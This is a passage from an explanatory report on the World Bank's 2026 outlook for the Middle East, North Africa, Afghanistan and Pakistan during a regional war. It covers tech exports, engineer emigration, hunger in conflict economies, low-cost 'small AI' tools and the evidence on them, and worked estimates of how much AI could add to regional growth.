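Tourism and air travel have also fallen outside the Gulf, according to a summary of the Bank's report in an opinion article by Abu Rumman (2026), a political scientist at the University of Jordan. Distance from the fighting probably explains some of the differences between countries. Morocco is far away and its tourism has held up, while Jordan borders Iraq and its tourism depends on visitors believing that the whole region is safe.

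The Bank lists Morocco among the economies under notable debt or financing pressure, but in early September investors demanded a smaller premium to hold Moroccan government bonds than before the war. Heat is a more immediate danger. About 28% of Moroccans live in areas where El Niño will probably push temperatures above exceptional levels between October and December, and this could damage the farming that helped growth in 2025.

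Growth of 4.3% may not create many jobs. In June the Bank expected hiring in the region's oil and gas importers to remain subdued in 2027 and 2028, even as energy prices fell and tourism recovered. It attributed this partly to weak labour markets and rigid economic structures. It also expected Egypt, Pakistan and Tunisia to tighten their budgets, which would leave their governments less money for training or digital services.

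### What Morocco and Tunisia export

The Bank found that Morocco and Tunisia have become the region's main exporters of AI-related products. These are most likely physical goods, because the Bank discusses them alongside high-tech exports and global technology supply chains. The World Trade Organization uses a similar category, "AI-enabling goods", which includes chips, computers, network equipment and some of the materials used to make them.

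Under a definition like that, a chip can count whether it goes into a data centre or a car. The French-Italian company STMicroelectronics assembles and tests chips at a large plant in Bouskoura, near Casablanca, and many of them go into cars. Tunisian factories make electronic components and cables, largely for European manufacturers. This industrial work is skilled, but it mostly involves supplying parts, some of which have little to do with AI.

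The amounts are modest. High-tech goods make up about 5% of Morocco's manufactured exports and more than 7% of Tunisia's, against an average of 3.5% for the region's oil importers. Manufactured exports are worth very roughly $35 billion a year in Morocco and $17 billion in Tunisia, so high-tech sales come to about $1.8 billion and $1.2 billion. Sales of AI-related goods are probably smaller, because high-tech goods also include medicines and aircraft parts. Alexander estimates that data centres cost $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, so even the two countries' combined $3 billion of yearly high-tech sales would pay for only 150 to 300 MW.

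The European Union buys about two-thirds of each country's exports. The sea route to Europe doesn't pass through the Strait of Hormuz, so the countries' factories can keep shipping during the war, but they would lose sales if European carmakers cut production.

It is also fairly easy to be the region's largest technology exporter, because most of MENAAP sells oil, gas, clothing or food. The ranking probably leaves out re-exports, since traders in Dubai import and resell large quantities of phones and computers. The Bank considers these technology exports and the Gulf's digital investments too small, even combined, to offset the immediate costs of the war.

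Data on goods trade also leave out the companies in these countries that make AI. InstaDeep, which builds AI systems for logistics and biology, started in Tunis in 2014 and later moved its headquarters to London. BioNTech, a German drug company, bought it in 2023. InstaDeep's software doesn't appear in customs records, and neither does the programming that Pakistani freelancers sell to American clients. Pakistan's sales of software and IT services are larger than the estimated high-tech goods exports of Morocco and Tunisia combined.

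### Engineers who leave for the OECD and the Gulf

EconoTimes reported from the November event that the region's supply of engineers is growing, but that many are moving to the OECD's mostly rich member countries and to Gulf states such as Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

Researchers usually measure such moves with censuses or with online professional profiles. Censuses show where people were born and what they studied, but most countries hold one only every ten years. Profiles are more current, and the calculation is simple:

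net migration rate = (arrivals - departures) / engineers with profiles in the country

If 100,000 engineers in Egypt have profiles, and in one year 3,000 of them move abroad while 1,000 others arrive, the net migration rate is -2%. This method probably exaggerates emigration, because engineers who hope to work abroad have more reason to keep a profile.

According to official Egyptian figures, about 9.5 million Egyptians live abroad, and the largest group among them is people with higher qualifications, including doctors, scientists and engineers. This total has built up over decades and covers every occupation, so it doesn't show how many engineers leave each year.

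Emigration can benefit a family and still hurt employers in the country she leaves. Suppose an engineer who earns $8,000 a year in Cairo takes a job in Riyadh for $36,000 and sends her family $10,000 a year. Egypt loses at least $8,000 of output, including the tax on her salary, and receives $10,000 in foreign currency, so on those figures it gains slightly. But if she was the only person at a hospital who could run its records system, and four colleagues now work more slowly without her, Egypt probably loses overall.

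The prospect of working abroad can also increase the number of engineers at home, because it makes an engineering degree more valuable and some of the students drawn to the degree never leave. India's software industry grew partly in this way, with help from engineers who returned from the United States with experience and contacts. The region's growing supply of engineers fits this pattern, but the reason may simply be that universities are admitting more students.

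The war could send some engineers home, especially from Qatar, where the economy is shrinking most. They would bring skills and savings, but their remittances would stop at once, and they would have to look for work in countries where hiring is weak.

Remote work looks better for the home country than emigration because the engineer spends her foreign salary there and may pay tax on it. But local firms still have to compete with foreign employers for her time, so it doesn't solve their skills shortage. Remote work is also risky, since AI agents can now do much of the routine programming that companies send abroad.

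Emigration is probably more a result of the readiness gap than its main cause. If only 16% of firms have launched anything new in three years, many engineers who stayed would have little advanced work to do. Governments would therefore gain more from making local firms better places to work than from trying to stop engineers leaving.

### Morocco: firms, call centres and a planned AI hub

A World Bank survey of Moroccan firms in 2024 found that nearly all of them used basic digital tools. A third had adopted advanced software, but fewer than half of those used it intensively. About 40% used cloud computing, and only 4.3% used AI or big data analysis. Firms named cost as the main obstacle to adopting new technology.

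The 4.3% adoption figure is probably too low for late 2026. AI tools have improved and spread since 2024, and a survey of firms' adoption may miss employees who draft letters with a free chatbot. The low rate of intensive software use is harder to dismiss, because it suggests many firms lack the digital records AI needs.

The government's Digital Morocco 2030 strategy, launched in 2024, aims to train 100,000 people a year in these skills by the end of the decade. There may not be jobs for all of them. Jemâa (2026), in *Rapport Banque Mondiale*, reports the Bank's finding that Morocco's digital transformation is unfinished, and that new methods at the national statistics office showed the labour market to be much more fragile than people had thought. If Moroccan firms don't hire the new graduates, many will work for French companies, remotely or in France.

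Outsourcing already employs well over 100,000 Moroccans, mostly serving French-speaking customers. That is only about 1% of the country's workers, but these are office jobs that educated young people can get. Call-centre work is also easy for AI to take on, because much of it is answering common questions and updating records. An AI agent that can do both may leave only complaints and unusual requests for people to handle.

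A fall in call-centre jobs in 2026 would not be clear evidence of this effect. In August France banned most sales calls to people who have not agreed to receive them, which removes work from Moroccan call centres whether or not they use AI. Customer-support jobs would be a better indicator than total employment, since the ban doesn't cover calls from customers seeking help.

Morocco, like Egypt, wants to become a regional AI hub. The Bank singles out the Nexus AI Factory, a planned $1.2 billion project that will run entirely on renewable energy. At Alexander's cost estimate, that sum would pay for 60 to 120 MW, less than the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. The Moroccan project could attract customers who want computing near Europe and away from the war, but data centres employ few people once they are built.

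The hub also does little about the obstacles Moroccan firms face, because they can already rent computing from abroad. Help with the cost of software and training would reach more firms. Clearer rules might too, since Morocco's national AI strategy lists the lack of a dedicated AI law as an obstacle.

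## Economies in conflict: hardship and low-cost AI tools

Many people in Afghanistan, Gaza, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen lack steady electricity. According to allAfrica, the World Bank thinks AI could still ease shortages of skilled workers and improve public services in economies like these, mainly through low-cost tools known as "small AI."

### Hunger and displacement in Gaza, Yemen and Lebanon

Half of Gaza's households are both displaced and short of food, according to EconoTimes, which reported figures from the Bank's November event. The total share of households short of food, including those not displaced, is at least as high and probably higher.

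In the accessible areas of Yemen, one in four children is acutely malnourished, meaning dangerously thin for their height, usually because of recent hunger or illness. The World Health Organization classes a rate of 15% as very high. Aid workers often can't survey children where the fighting is heaviest, so the rate for the whole country may be higher.

Conditions in Yemen were worsening when the Bank released its report. *Three in four families go hungry in parts of Yemen* (Le Poidevin, 2026) covers a warning about hunger that the UN's World Food Programme gave on 2 October, after a surge in fighting had driven tens of thousands of people from their homes and disrupted supplies to millions. In *Yemen's hunger crisis deepens quickly as conflict escalates* (2026), the agency also blames rising food prices. Hungry children can take weeks to become dangerously thin, so malnutrition could keep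 rising for a while even if the fighting stopped.

The number of people displaced within Lebanon has fallen from 1.2 million at the start of the war (about a fifth of the population) to 350,000 (about 6%), but the other 850,000 may not have returned to intact homes or to their old jobs. Inflation is above 15%, and diesel costs over 80% more, according to The Jerusalem Post. Many Lebanese depend on private diesel generators when the public grid is off, so the price increase also makes it more expensive to light a clinic or charge a phone.

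Fuel prices have risen by more than 40% in the West Bank and Gaza. In August the Bank warned that Palestinian growth in 2025 did not reflect a real recovery, according to the Palestinian media network Raya (2026). The growth was probably a base effect, because the war in Gaza had already shrunk the economy.

### Why Afghans became poorer on average while the economy grew

More than 4 million people had to return to Afghanistan from neighbouring countries in 2025 and 2026. The economy grew by 4.8% in 2025, but the population grew by about 11%, according to the World Bank's *Afghanistan's economy grows modestly as living standards decline* (2026). The change in output per person is

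(1 + output growth) / (1 + population growth) - 1 = 1.048 / 1.11 - 1 = -5.6%

Suppose a village of 100 people bakes 1,000 loaves a day, or ten each. A year later it bakes 1,048 loaves but has 111 people, so each person's share falls to about 9.4.

The returns account for most of the population growth. In May, the Bank put the number of returnees at 3.7 million, which would add nearly 9% to Afghanistan's earlier population of about 43 million. The rest would come from births exceeding deaths.

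The returnees also helped the economy grow, because they needed food, shelter and household goods. But Afghanistan imports many of these things and exports little. The Bank estimates that the current account deficit reached 36.1% of GDP in 2025, and foreign grants covered less of it than before.

The 5.6% fall in the average could have happened without any longtime resident of Afghanistan becoming poorer. In the village, the original 100 people might still bake 1,000 loaves while the 11 newcomers bake 48, or about four each. In practice, many longtime residents probably did lose out, because the newcomers compete with them for jobs and public services. Inflation also rose to 7.6% by March 2026.

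Output per person also doesn't measure all of the loss. An Afghan builder in Iran who sent money to his parents added nothing to Afghan GDP. If he has to come home and finds only occasional work, his small earnings raise GDP, but the family may have much less to live on.

The Bank expects output per person to fall further. In May it forecast that output would grow about 4% in 2026, or less if the war in the region lasted. If births exceed deaths by about 2.5% of the population a year, about 700,000 people returning that year would be enough to keep 4% growth from raising output per person.

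### Abu Rumman's criticism

Mohammad Abu Rumman, a political scientist at the University of Jordan, argues that the Bank describes the economic shock precisely but doesn't address the more dangerous question of what the shock will do to societies. His article appeared in Arabic on 4 November, and its title translates as "The Deferred Bill: What Goes Unsaid in the World Bank's Report". He doesn't dispute the Bank's figures or its explanation of the Gulf's losses.

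The Bank does discuss people as well as output. Its report covers food and fuel prices, cuts in humanitarian aid and El Niño's threat to food supplies, and its speakers in November described the hunger and displacement. But most of this concerns how people are living now, while Abu Rumman is asking what comes next, which presumably includes unrest, emigration and lost trust in governments.

Some of the economic harm from malnutrition comes years later. A child who goes hungry in the first years of life tends to do worse at school and earn less as an adult. These later effects do not lower Yemen's GDP in 2026 or 2027, the two years in the Bank's forecast.

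The regional growth rate is an especially poor measure of such harm. Yemen has about 5% of the region's people but well under 1% of its output, so if Yemen's economy shrank by a fifth, regional growth would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Abu Rumman's argument is therefore a fair criticism of the growth forecast, but it is too harsh if he means that the Bank ignored human suffering. In the Bank's defence, it can estimate lost oil output within weeks from production and shipping data, but nobody can predict unrest as precisely. The Bank could address this uncertainty with scenarios, like its bad case for world growth.

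### How small AI works

The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Jobs* (2026) defines small AI more by its purpose than by its size, as "practical, affordable applications designed for local languages, infrastructure, and budgets". Some of these applications run compact models on the phone itself. Others use the phone only to reach a model on a distant server, and that model can be very large.

For a model to run on a phone, it has to fit in the phone's memory:

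memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A language model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each needs 14 gigabytes of memory, far more than a cheap smartphone has. Developers can train a smaller model, often on a larger model's answers, and can round each parameter so that it takes up fewer bits. A model with 1 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs only half a gigabyte. It fits on the phone, but it contains less knowledge and makes more mistakes. A model that only recognises leaf diseases can work with 4 million parameters, which at 8 bits each take up 4 megabytes, about as much as one photograph.

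Small models also use less power. A phone battery holds roughly 15 watt-hours, so running a language model nonstop at 5 watts would drain it in three hours. An app that checks a photograph of a leaf takes about a second, so a farmer with a small solar charger could use it through days of power cuts.

The World Bank also counts tools that work through text messages and voice calls.

| Tool | Where the model runs | What the user needs | Works without a mobile network? |
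|---|---|---|---|
| Offline app | On the phone | A smartphone and one download | Yes |
| Text messages | On a server | Any mobile phone, and the ability to read | No |
| Voice calls | On a server | Any mobile phone | No |
| WhatsApp | On a server | A phone that supports WhatsApp, and some mobile data | No |

Only the offline app keeps working when the network fails. In September 2025, for example, the Taliban cut off internet and mobile phone service across Afghanistan for about two days. Even in ordinary times, text and voice tools depend on phone masts, which also need electricity.

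Another drawback of text messages is that each holds only 70 characters in Arabic script, which Pashto and Urdu also use, compared with 160 in English. A 350-character answer takes six messages in Arabic and three in English.

Voice tools suit people who can't read, including most adults in Afghanistan, but transcribing speech adds a step where the software can make mistakes. If it transcribes 90% of questions correctly and answers 90% of those correctly, only 81% of callers get good advice.

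### A farmer with a diseased crop

In one of the report's two examples, a farmer gets a diagnosis of a crop disease from an offline app. The farmer photographs a leaf, and the model gives each disease on its list a score. The app then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + ... + exp(*z*ₙ))

where *z*ᵢ is the score for disease *i*. For a wheat leaf, suppose the scores are 2 for rust, 1 for leaf blotch and 0 for a healthy plant. The probabilities are then about 67%, 24% and 9%. A well-designed app would request another photograph before recommending a fungicide, because there is a one-in-three chance that the leaf doesn't have rust.

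The probabilities always add up to 100%, even if the real disease isn't on the list. A farmer whose wheat has a new disease is therefore told it has one of the listed diseases, unless the developers include a way to reject unfamiliar pictures.

Test results for such apps depend heavily on the photographs used. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (2016), Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé trained a model on about 54,000 leaf pictures taken under controlled conditions. It correctly identified more than 99% of similar pictures but only about 31% of pictures from other sources.

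Later apps did better in real fields. Mrisho and colleagues (2020) tested Nuru, an offline app for cassava, in East Africa. It recognised symptoms correctly 65% of the time, compared with 40% to 58% for government farm advisers and 18% to 31% for farmers. Checking six leaves per plant raised its accuracy to between 74% and 88%. This is good evidence that an offline app can beat the advice most farmers have, at least for one crop, but the researchers did not measure harvests or incomes.

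Suggesting a treatment for a crop disease is harder than identifying it. In the World Bank's *Making AI Work for All* (2026), Lana Graf of the International Finance Corporation, the Bank's private investment arm, said that apps could offer useful suggestions about what to do next if developers built and curated better data. Syrian or Yemeni farmers would need advice that suits local seeds and soils and relies on products sold in local shops, and war makes the necessary data hard to collect.

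### A nurse with a basic smartphone

The report's other example is a nurse who uses a basic smartphone to get help with clinical decisions. She might enter a child's age, temperature and symptoms and receive a list of likely illnesses, questions to ask and signs that the child needs a hospital. This could be the only second opinion available in a village clinic without a doctor.

Some of the most urgent decisions don't need AI. A nurse can identify acute malnutrition in children under five by measuring around the upper arm with a paper tape. Less than 12.5 centimetres indicates acute malnutrition, and less than 11.5 centimetres indicates a severe case. AI would be more useful for diagnosing illnesses with overlapping symptoms, such as malaria, pneumonia and typhoid, which can all cause fever.

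The largest trial of this kind of help took place in Nairobi. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by the company Penda Health. They randomly gave some clinicians a GPT-4o-based tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say later that they felt no better. Clinicians ignored many serious warnings until Penda coached them. Staff from OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, helped run the study, so independent trials would be useful.

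An independent study in Nigeria was less encouraging. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, published around the start of 2026, Abaluck, Pless, Ravi and colleagues had health workers at two clinics write a plan for each patient, then revise it after seeing a language model's advice. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients. Doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

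The Nigerian result weakens the evidence from Nairobi, because reviewers there also judged care from written records, and an AI tool can make notes more complete without making treatment much better. Both trials used large models over an internet connection, so neither shows how well a compact model would work on a cheap phone.

### Trials in schools and small businesses

Johan Bjurman Bergman, a digital specialist at the World Bank, cited an AI maths tutor that students in Ghana use over WhatsApp. He said that those who used it for an hour a day for eight months gained an extra year of learning, at a cost of five dollars each. The published evaluation, by Henkel and colleagues (2024), describes only two half-hour sessions a week, which makes the result more impressive, if it is right. Students with the tutor improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than those without it, enough to move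 an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. But the study covered only about 1,000 students in 11 schools, so a few unusually good or bad schools could have changed the result.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Benin City, southern Nigeria. Secondary students practised English with Microsoft's Copilot after school for six weeks while teachers guided them. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations relative to students outside the programme. Floods and teacher strikes kept some students away.

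In both school studies, the students who used AI also got extra lesson time. Well-run extra lessons without AI might have produced some of the gain, so the studies are better evidence for the whole programmes than for AI itself.

AI advice can also do harm. In an experiment with 640 Kenyan small-business owners, first published in 2023, Otis and colleagues tested an AI adviser delivered over WhatsApp. On average it made no difference to business performance. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse. A trader in a displacement camp may have more in common with the struggling owners.

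None of these trials took place in a war zone. The closest evidence from the region is about a different use of AI. Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2023) used mobile phone records from Afghanistan's Balkh province to predict which households were extremely poor. The predictions were about as accurate as standard household surveys, but they covered only families with phones. The researchers checked the predictions against existing data but did not test whether using them to distribute aid would help anyone.

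Conflict could make the results better or worse. AI advice is more useful where there is no doctor or teacher to ask. But the trials depended on working clinics, paid staff and participants who stayed in one place for weeks or months, and these conditions may not hold for displaced families.

### What small AI still needs

The Bank says that small AI tools widen the opportunities people already have while governments build the foundations, according to allAfrica, but it doesn't present them as a substitute for basic investment. It identifies intermittent electricity, limited connectivity and weak institutions as the main constraints in conflict economies. Roy (2026), in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, reports that the Bank similarly warns developing countries in general that AI may widen the gaps between countries without such foundations.

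A made-up example shows why the foundations matter so much. Suppose a farmer has an 80% chance of having a charged phone when disease appears, a 75% chance of a correct diagnosis, a 50% chance of finding the right fungicide in a shop and a 60% chance of being able to afford it. The chance of treating the crop correctly is

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 18%

With an app that is right only 40% of the time, the chance would be about 10%, so the better app nearly doubles it. Keeping the shop fully stocked would double it again, to 36%. If fighting closes the road and the shop has no fungicide, the chance is zero however good the app is.

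An AI tool on a phone can help a nurse decide what to do, but it can't make up for a shortage of nurses. In December 2024 the Taliban banned women from training as nurses and midwives. Many Afghan families don't let male health workers treat women, so the ban will leave some women with nobody to treat them.

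## How much growth AI could add to the region

The World Bank's October report doesn't appear to estimate how much AI could add to the region's growth. Accounts of the report and of its November event include the share of jobs that AI could automate or assist, but no figure for output. The forecast of 7.8% growth in 2027 depends on oil, gas and trade recovering, so it isn't an estimate of AI's effect.

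The job shares do make a rough estimate possible, because they are the first input in the calculation economists usually use.

### The standard calculation

The calculation multiplies three numbers:

gain in output = share of work affected × share of that work where people adopt AI × productivity gain where they do

As an illustration, take 16% of jobs. That is close to the World Bank's estimate of the jobs AI could assist in developing economies, and near the middle of its range for MENAAP. Suppose a quarter of the workers in those jobs adopt AI and each of them then produces 20% more:

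0.16 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If AI raises output 0.8% above what it would otherwise have been, and the gain takes ten years to arrive, it adds 0.08 percentage points a year to growth, so growth of 3.5% becomes about 3.6%. The region's output is very roughly $4.5 trillion a year, so a 0.8% gain is about $36 billion.

The 25% and the 20% are assumptions, but some evidence supports both. According to the World Bank, about 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States. Probably only a few employees use it in many of those firms, so getting a quarter of exposed workers to use AI would be real progress for most of MENAAP.

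The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), a research review published in June, cites a 15% productivity gain from AI among customer-support agents in the Philippines. Some studies find gains of 50% or more on particular tasks, but a worker who becomes 50% faster at tasks that fill 40% of her day produces only about 15% more overall.

The table changes the inputs one at a time, then all together.

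| Case | Jobs affected | Adoption | Productivity gain | Total gain in output | Points a year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 16% | 25% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.08 |
| Fewer jobs | 13% | 25% | 20% | 0.65% | 0.07 |
| More jobs | 20% | 25% | 20% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| Low adoption | 16% | 10% | 20% | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| High adoption | 16% | 75% | 20% | 2.4% | 0.24 |
| Small gain | 16% | 25% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.04 |
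| Large gain | 16% | 25% | 50% | 2.0% | 0.20 |
| Everything low | 13% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Everything high | 20% | 75% | 50% | 7.5% | 0.75 |

Raising the share of jobs from 13% to 20%, the Bank's range, adds only about a third of a percentage point to output in total, while raising adoption from 10% to 75% adds about two points.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every job as an equal share of the economy, but strictly it should use the share of output that the affected work produces. Suppose exposed workers earn one and a half times the average wage, so that 16% of workers earn 24% of all wages. If wages make up half of output, the affected work is worth 12% of output and the gain falls from 0.8% to 0.6%. In an oil exporter where wages are 30% of output, the gain falls to less than 0.4%. Firms may later buy more equipment for their more productive staff, which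 would raise the gain again.

The illustration also ignores jobs that AI could automate, perhaps 6% of the region's total. If employers automated a quarter of them, they could produce the same output with 1.5% fewer workers. Total output would rise by about 1.5%, nearly twice the gain in the illustration, if all the displaced workers found equally productive jobs elsewhere, but it wouldn't rise at all if none found work. The second outcome is a serious possibility in a region where youth unemployment was 24.4% in 2023, almost twice the world average, according to the Economic Research Forum's *The risks of a two-speed AI economy in MENA*.

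New products and faster research could be much larger omissions. The formula measures how much more cheaply people can do existing work, so it leaves out the value of a drug or crop variety that nobody would otherwise have invented. The most optimistic economists cited in the Bank's June review expect much of AI's benefit to come this way. MENAAP could gain even from inventions made elsewhere, since it can import the drug or the seed.

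The estimate also omits effects that would lower it. As AI makes some services cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on things it can't easily improve, such as building work or care for the elderly. The industries that improve most slowly then hold back the whole economy, which economists call Baumol's growth disease. Rich countries might also use automation to bring home work that they now buy from poorer ones, which would undermine growth led by exports, as NL4WorldBank points out. Call centres in Egypt and Morocco could lose customers even if they adopted AI themselves.

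Two further effects depend on how statisticians measure GDP. Building data centres adds to GDP before anyone uses them, but statisticians subtract the cost of imported equipment. If a Gulf state spends $10 billion on a data centre and $7 billion of that goes on foreign chips and equipment, the project adds about $3 billion to GDP during construction. Statistics offices also often value public services at what they cost to provide. If AI helps a public-sector nurse make fewer wrong diagnoses, measured GDP may not rise even though her patients are better off.

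### How published estimates compare

The estimates in the June review differ by a factor of about 14. Most are for the United States and assume a one-time gain spread over roughly ten years.

| Source of growth | Where | Points added to yearly productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI, cautious estimate (Acemoglu) | United States | 0.07 |
| AI, midpoint of the estimates | Mostly United States | 0.6 |
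| AI, optimistic estimate (Briggs and Kodnani) | United States | About 1 |
| Computers and the internet | United States | 0.5 |
| Electricity | Europe | 0.9 |

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gets his low figure by estimating that within ten years AI will profitably take on about 4.6% of American work by value and cut the cost of that work by roughly 15%, which comes to 0.7% in total. He expects complex tasks to be hard to automate, but that assumption looks much weaker now that AI agents can carry out long pieces of office work alone, which they couldn't do when he published the first version of his paper in 2024.

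Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, the economists behind the high figure, work for Goldman Sachs, an investment bank that earns money from companies and markets lifted by enthusiasm for AI. That is a reason to check their assumptions, which are demanding. American studies estimate that AI will make between 5% and 15% of tasks more productive. Even at 15%, adding one percentage point to growth each year for ten years would require a productivity gain of about 70% on each of those tasks, unless some of the growth came from outside the simple formula.

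The midpoint of 0.6 would also be hard for MENAAP to reach. It adds up to about 6% over ten years. If AI affected 16% of jobs, every worker in those jobs would have to adopt it and produce 38% more to reach that total. The midpoint is only halfway between the ends of a wide range, so it doesn't show that most researchers expect about 0.6.

The World Bank uses these estimates to build three global scenarios for 2026 to 2039. Without AI, productivity would grow by about 0.8% a year. The first scenario adds 0.6 points, the second adds one point, and the third raises productivity growth to 2.7% a year, which matches the best ten years on record in any economy. By 2039, world output would be about 9%, 15% and 30% higher than without AI. Only the third scenario would clearly return growth to its pace in the 2000s.

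All three scenarios use the same gain for rich and developing countries, which the Bank considers especially optimistic for developing ones. The few studies that estimate the effect on developing countries separately generally find much smaller gains. One, by IMF economists, puts the effect on growth in advanced economies at more than twice that in low-income countries.

The World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Bain have published a far larger figure, $1 trillion by 2030. If this means $1 trillion a year, it equals more than a fifth of the region's output. If it is a total for 2026 to 2030 that builds up steadily from zero, the gain in 2030 alone would be about $330 billion, or 7% of output. Even full adoption adds only 3.2% in the illustration, so on either reading the figure is too large to come from ordinary productivity gains in existing jobs. Bain sells advice on adopting AI,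 and many of the Forum's member companies sell AI, so both organisations have an interest in a large number. The figure is better read as a claim about what might be possible than as a forecast.

In 2022 the World Bank calculated that fully digitising the economies of the Middle East and North Africa could raise GDP per person by at least 46% over 30 years, a gain of $1.6 trillion in the long run, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank*. That is about 1.3% a year, more than the optimistic estimate for AI in the United States. The estimate covers digital technology in general and assumes that everyone uses it, but adoption has been slow.

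Over the next ten years, about 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year seems a reasonable guess for how much AI could add to growth in MENAAP. The low end is close to the illustration. The high end is half the midpoint for the United States, which fits the IMF finding about poorer countries. Growth could be much faster if AI speeds up research and the results spread quickly.

The war's effects are large by comparison. The Bank forecasts that output in 2027 will still be about 2% below the path it expected before the war. AI would take 20 years to add that much if it added 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, and about seven years if it added 0.3 points.

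### Whether AI will widen the region's divide

The Economic Research Forum column argues that the Middle East and North Africa may become a "two-speed AI economy", in which some countries quickly gain higher productivity and better jobs from AI while others fall behind. Job losses are part of the concern, but the column describes "technological marginalisation" as the greater danger, in which workers and firms stay in unproductive activities while investment, digital industries and careers gather elsewhere.

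The World Bank argues that a country's mix of occupations determines how much of its work AI could affect. Whether firms adopt AI depends on their data, money, managers and staff. Where they do, it may replace workers or make them more valuable. Countries that can build new services on AI keep more of the income, while those that only buy foreign systems become more efficient but create few good jobs.

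On the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which the column uses, Tunisia (0.47), Morocco (0.43) and Egypt (0.39) all score below Jordan (0.48). Jordan is almost as far ahead of Egypt as it is behind Saudi Arabia, which supports the column's point that the divide won't simply be between the Gulf and everyone else. There are also divides within countries, such as between big banks and small shops or between capital cities and the provinces. In 2023, 31.5% of the region's young people, and 44.2% of its young women, were not in work, education or training, so few of them would learn to use AI from an employer.

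The standard formula gives a rough estimate of how fast the income gap might grow. Suppose AI can assist 18.7% of jobs in a rich Gulf state and half of those workers adopt it, while in a poor country it can assist 12% of jobs and a tenth of those workers adopt it. With a 20% productivity gain in both, output rises by 1.9% in the first and 0.2% in the second. The existing income gap is many times larger than this difference of less than two percentage points over ten years. The two-speed argument therefore depends mostly on the last step, in which new industries and the engineers they need gather in a few places. The formula doesn't capture this concentration, and the flow of engineers to the Gulf suggests that it has begun.

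The World Bank hopes that AI will narrow divides, because it makes expert help cheap in places with few experts. The Bank also notes that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity took 40 and the internet took 20, whereas middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

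That comparison makes AI's spread look more equal than it is. ChatGPT reached these countries quickly because it needs only an internet connection, and internet access had already been spreading there for 20 years. Middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people but only 40% of ChatGPT use, according to the June review, and low-income countries have less than 1% of use. People in rich countries therefore still use it several times as much as people elsewhere.

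There is better evidence that AI can narrow gaps between workers. In some occupations it helps the least experienced most, which would suit countries with many new graduates and few senior staff to train them. But the June review also cites early evidence that the potential gains rise with income, and in the Kenyan experiment with small businesses, struggling owners did worse with AI advice. Between countries, the two-speed outcome looks more likely over the next few years, since it would happen if nothing changed, whereas the Bank's hopeful outcome requires governments to do a lot of work first.

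### What the World Bank advises governments to do

The Bank gives much the same advice to developing countries in every region. It says governments should build the foundations for AI, improve skills, use AI in public services, and set rules that encourage innovation while managing risks. In the formula, the first two steps mainly raise adoption.

The World Bank puts electricity and connectivity ahead of advanced computing. Its *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) recommends that countries first use and adapt existing tools, and warns against costly attempts to copy the most advanced AI before the basics are in place. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the *World Development Report*, said that "the window to get this right is narrow". The first step for Yemen is electricity, while Morocco, where the power is mostly reliable, would more likely start by putting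 firms' records in order.

Skills policy has to reach people outside formal jobs, because employers rarely train informal workers. The Economic Research Forum column proposes short courses with certificates that several countries recognise, and training support that workers keep when they change jobs. The Bank's June review adds social protection for workers who have to find new occupations. Helping them matters for growth as well as fairness, because automation raises output only if the people it replaces find other work.

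Public services are a good place to start because a ministry can decide to adopt AI without waiting for thousands of firms. A tax office that reads paper returns automatically would also build the digital records and local-language data that other AI tools need. But a mistake in a public system reaches everyone at once. A faulty benefits system could cut off thousands of families in a day, so officials should test such tools on a small group first and let people appeal to a person.

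Governments can make good rules for AI at little cost. A law that settles who may use health records and who is liable for bad advice from an AI system would let hospitals and banks make decisions they now put off. Rules that favour state-owned companies would slow AI adoption.

### How governments could pay for it

The war has left most of the region's governments with less money for any of this. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan and Tunisia have tighter budgets and pay more to borrow, partly because insurance against the conflict costs more, according to The Jerusalem Post. In April, Kuwait and Qatar faced the most severe short-term pressure on public finances in the Gulf, according to MEED's *World Bank slashes GCC growth forecast to 1.3%* (2026), though both have wealth funds to draw on.

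Borrowing to prepare for AI could eventually raise enough tax revenue to cover the interest, but it would take years. Suppose a government borrows 1% of GDP at 8% interest to spend on connections and training. The interest costs 0.08% of GDP a year. If the programme produces the whole 0.8% gain in the illustration over ten years, and the state collects 15% of the extra output in tax, its annual revenue eventually rises by 0.12% of GDP. The extra revenue would cover the interest from the seventh year, or from the tenth if the interest rate were 12%. If the programme produced only half the gain, the extra revenue would never cover the interest at either rate. Governments under pressure from lenders will find it hard to wait that long, although electricity and schooling have many benefits besides AI.

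Governments can start with the least expensive steps. Improving rules, competition and record-keeping takes staff time more than loans, and offices that are already online can pay a monthly fee for AI tools instead of making a large investment. Power lines and mobile masts need outside money. Private companies may build them in Egypt or Morocco, where enough customers can pay, but conflict makes investors demand higher returns.

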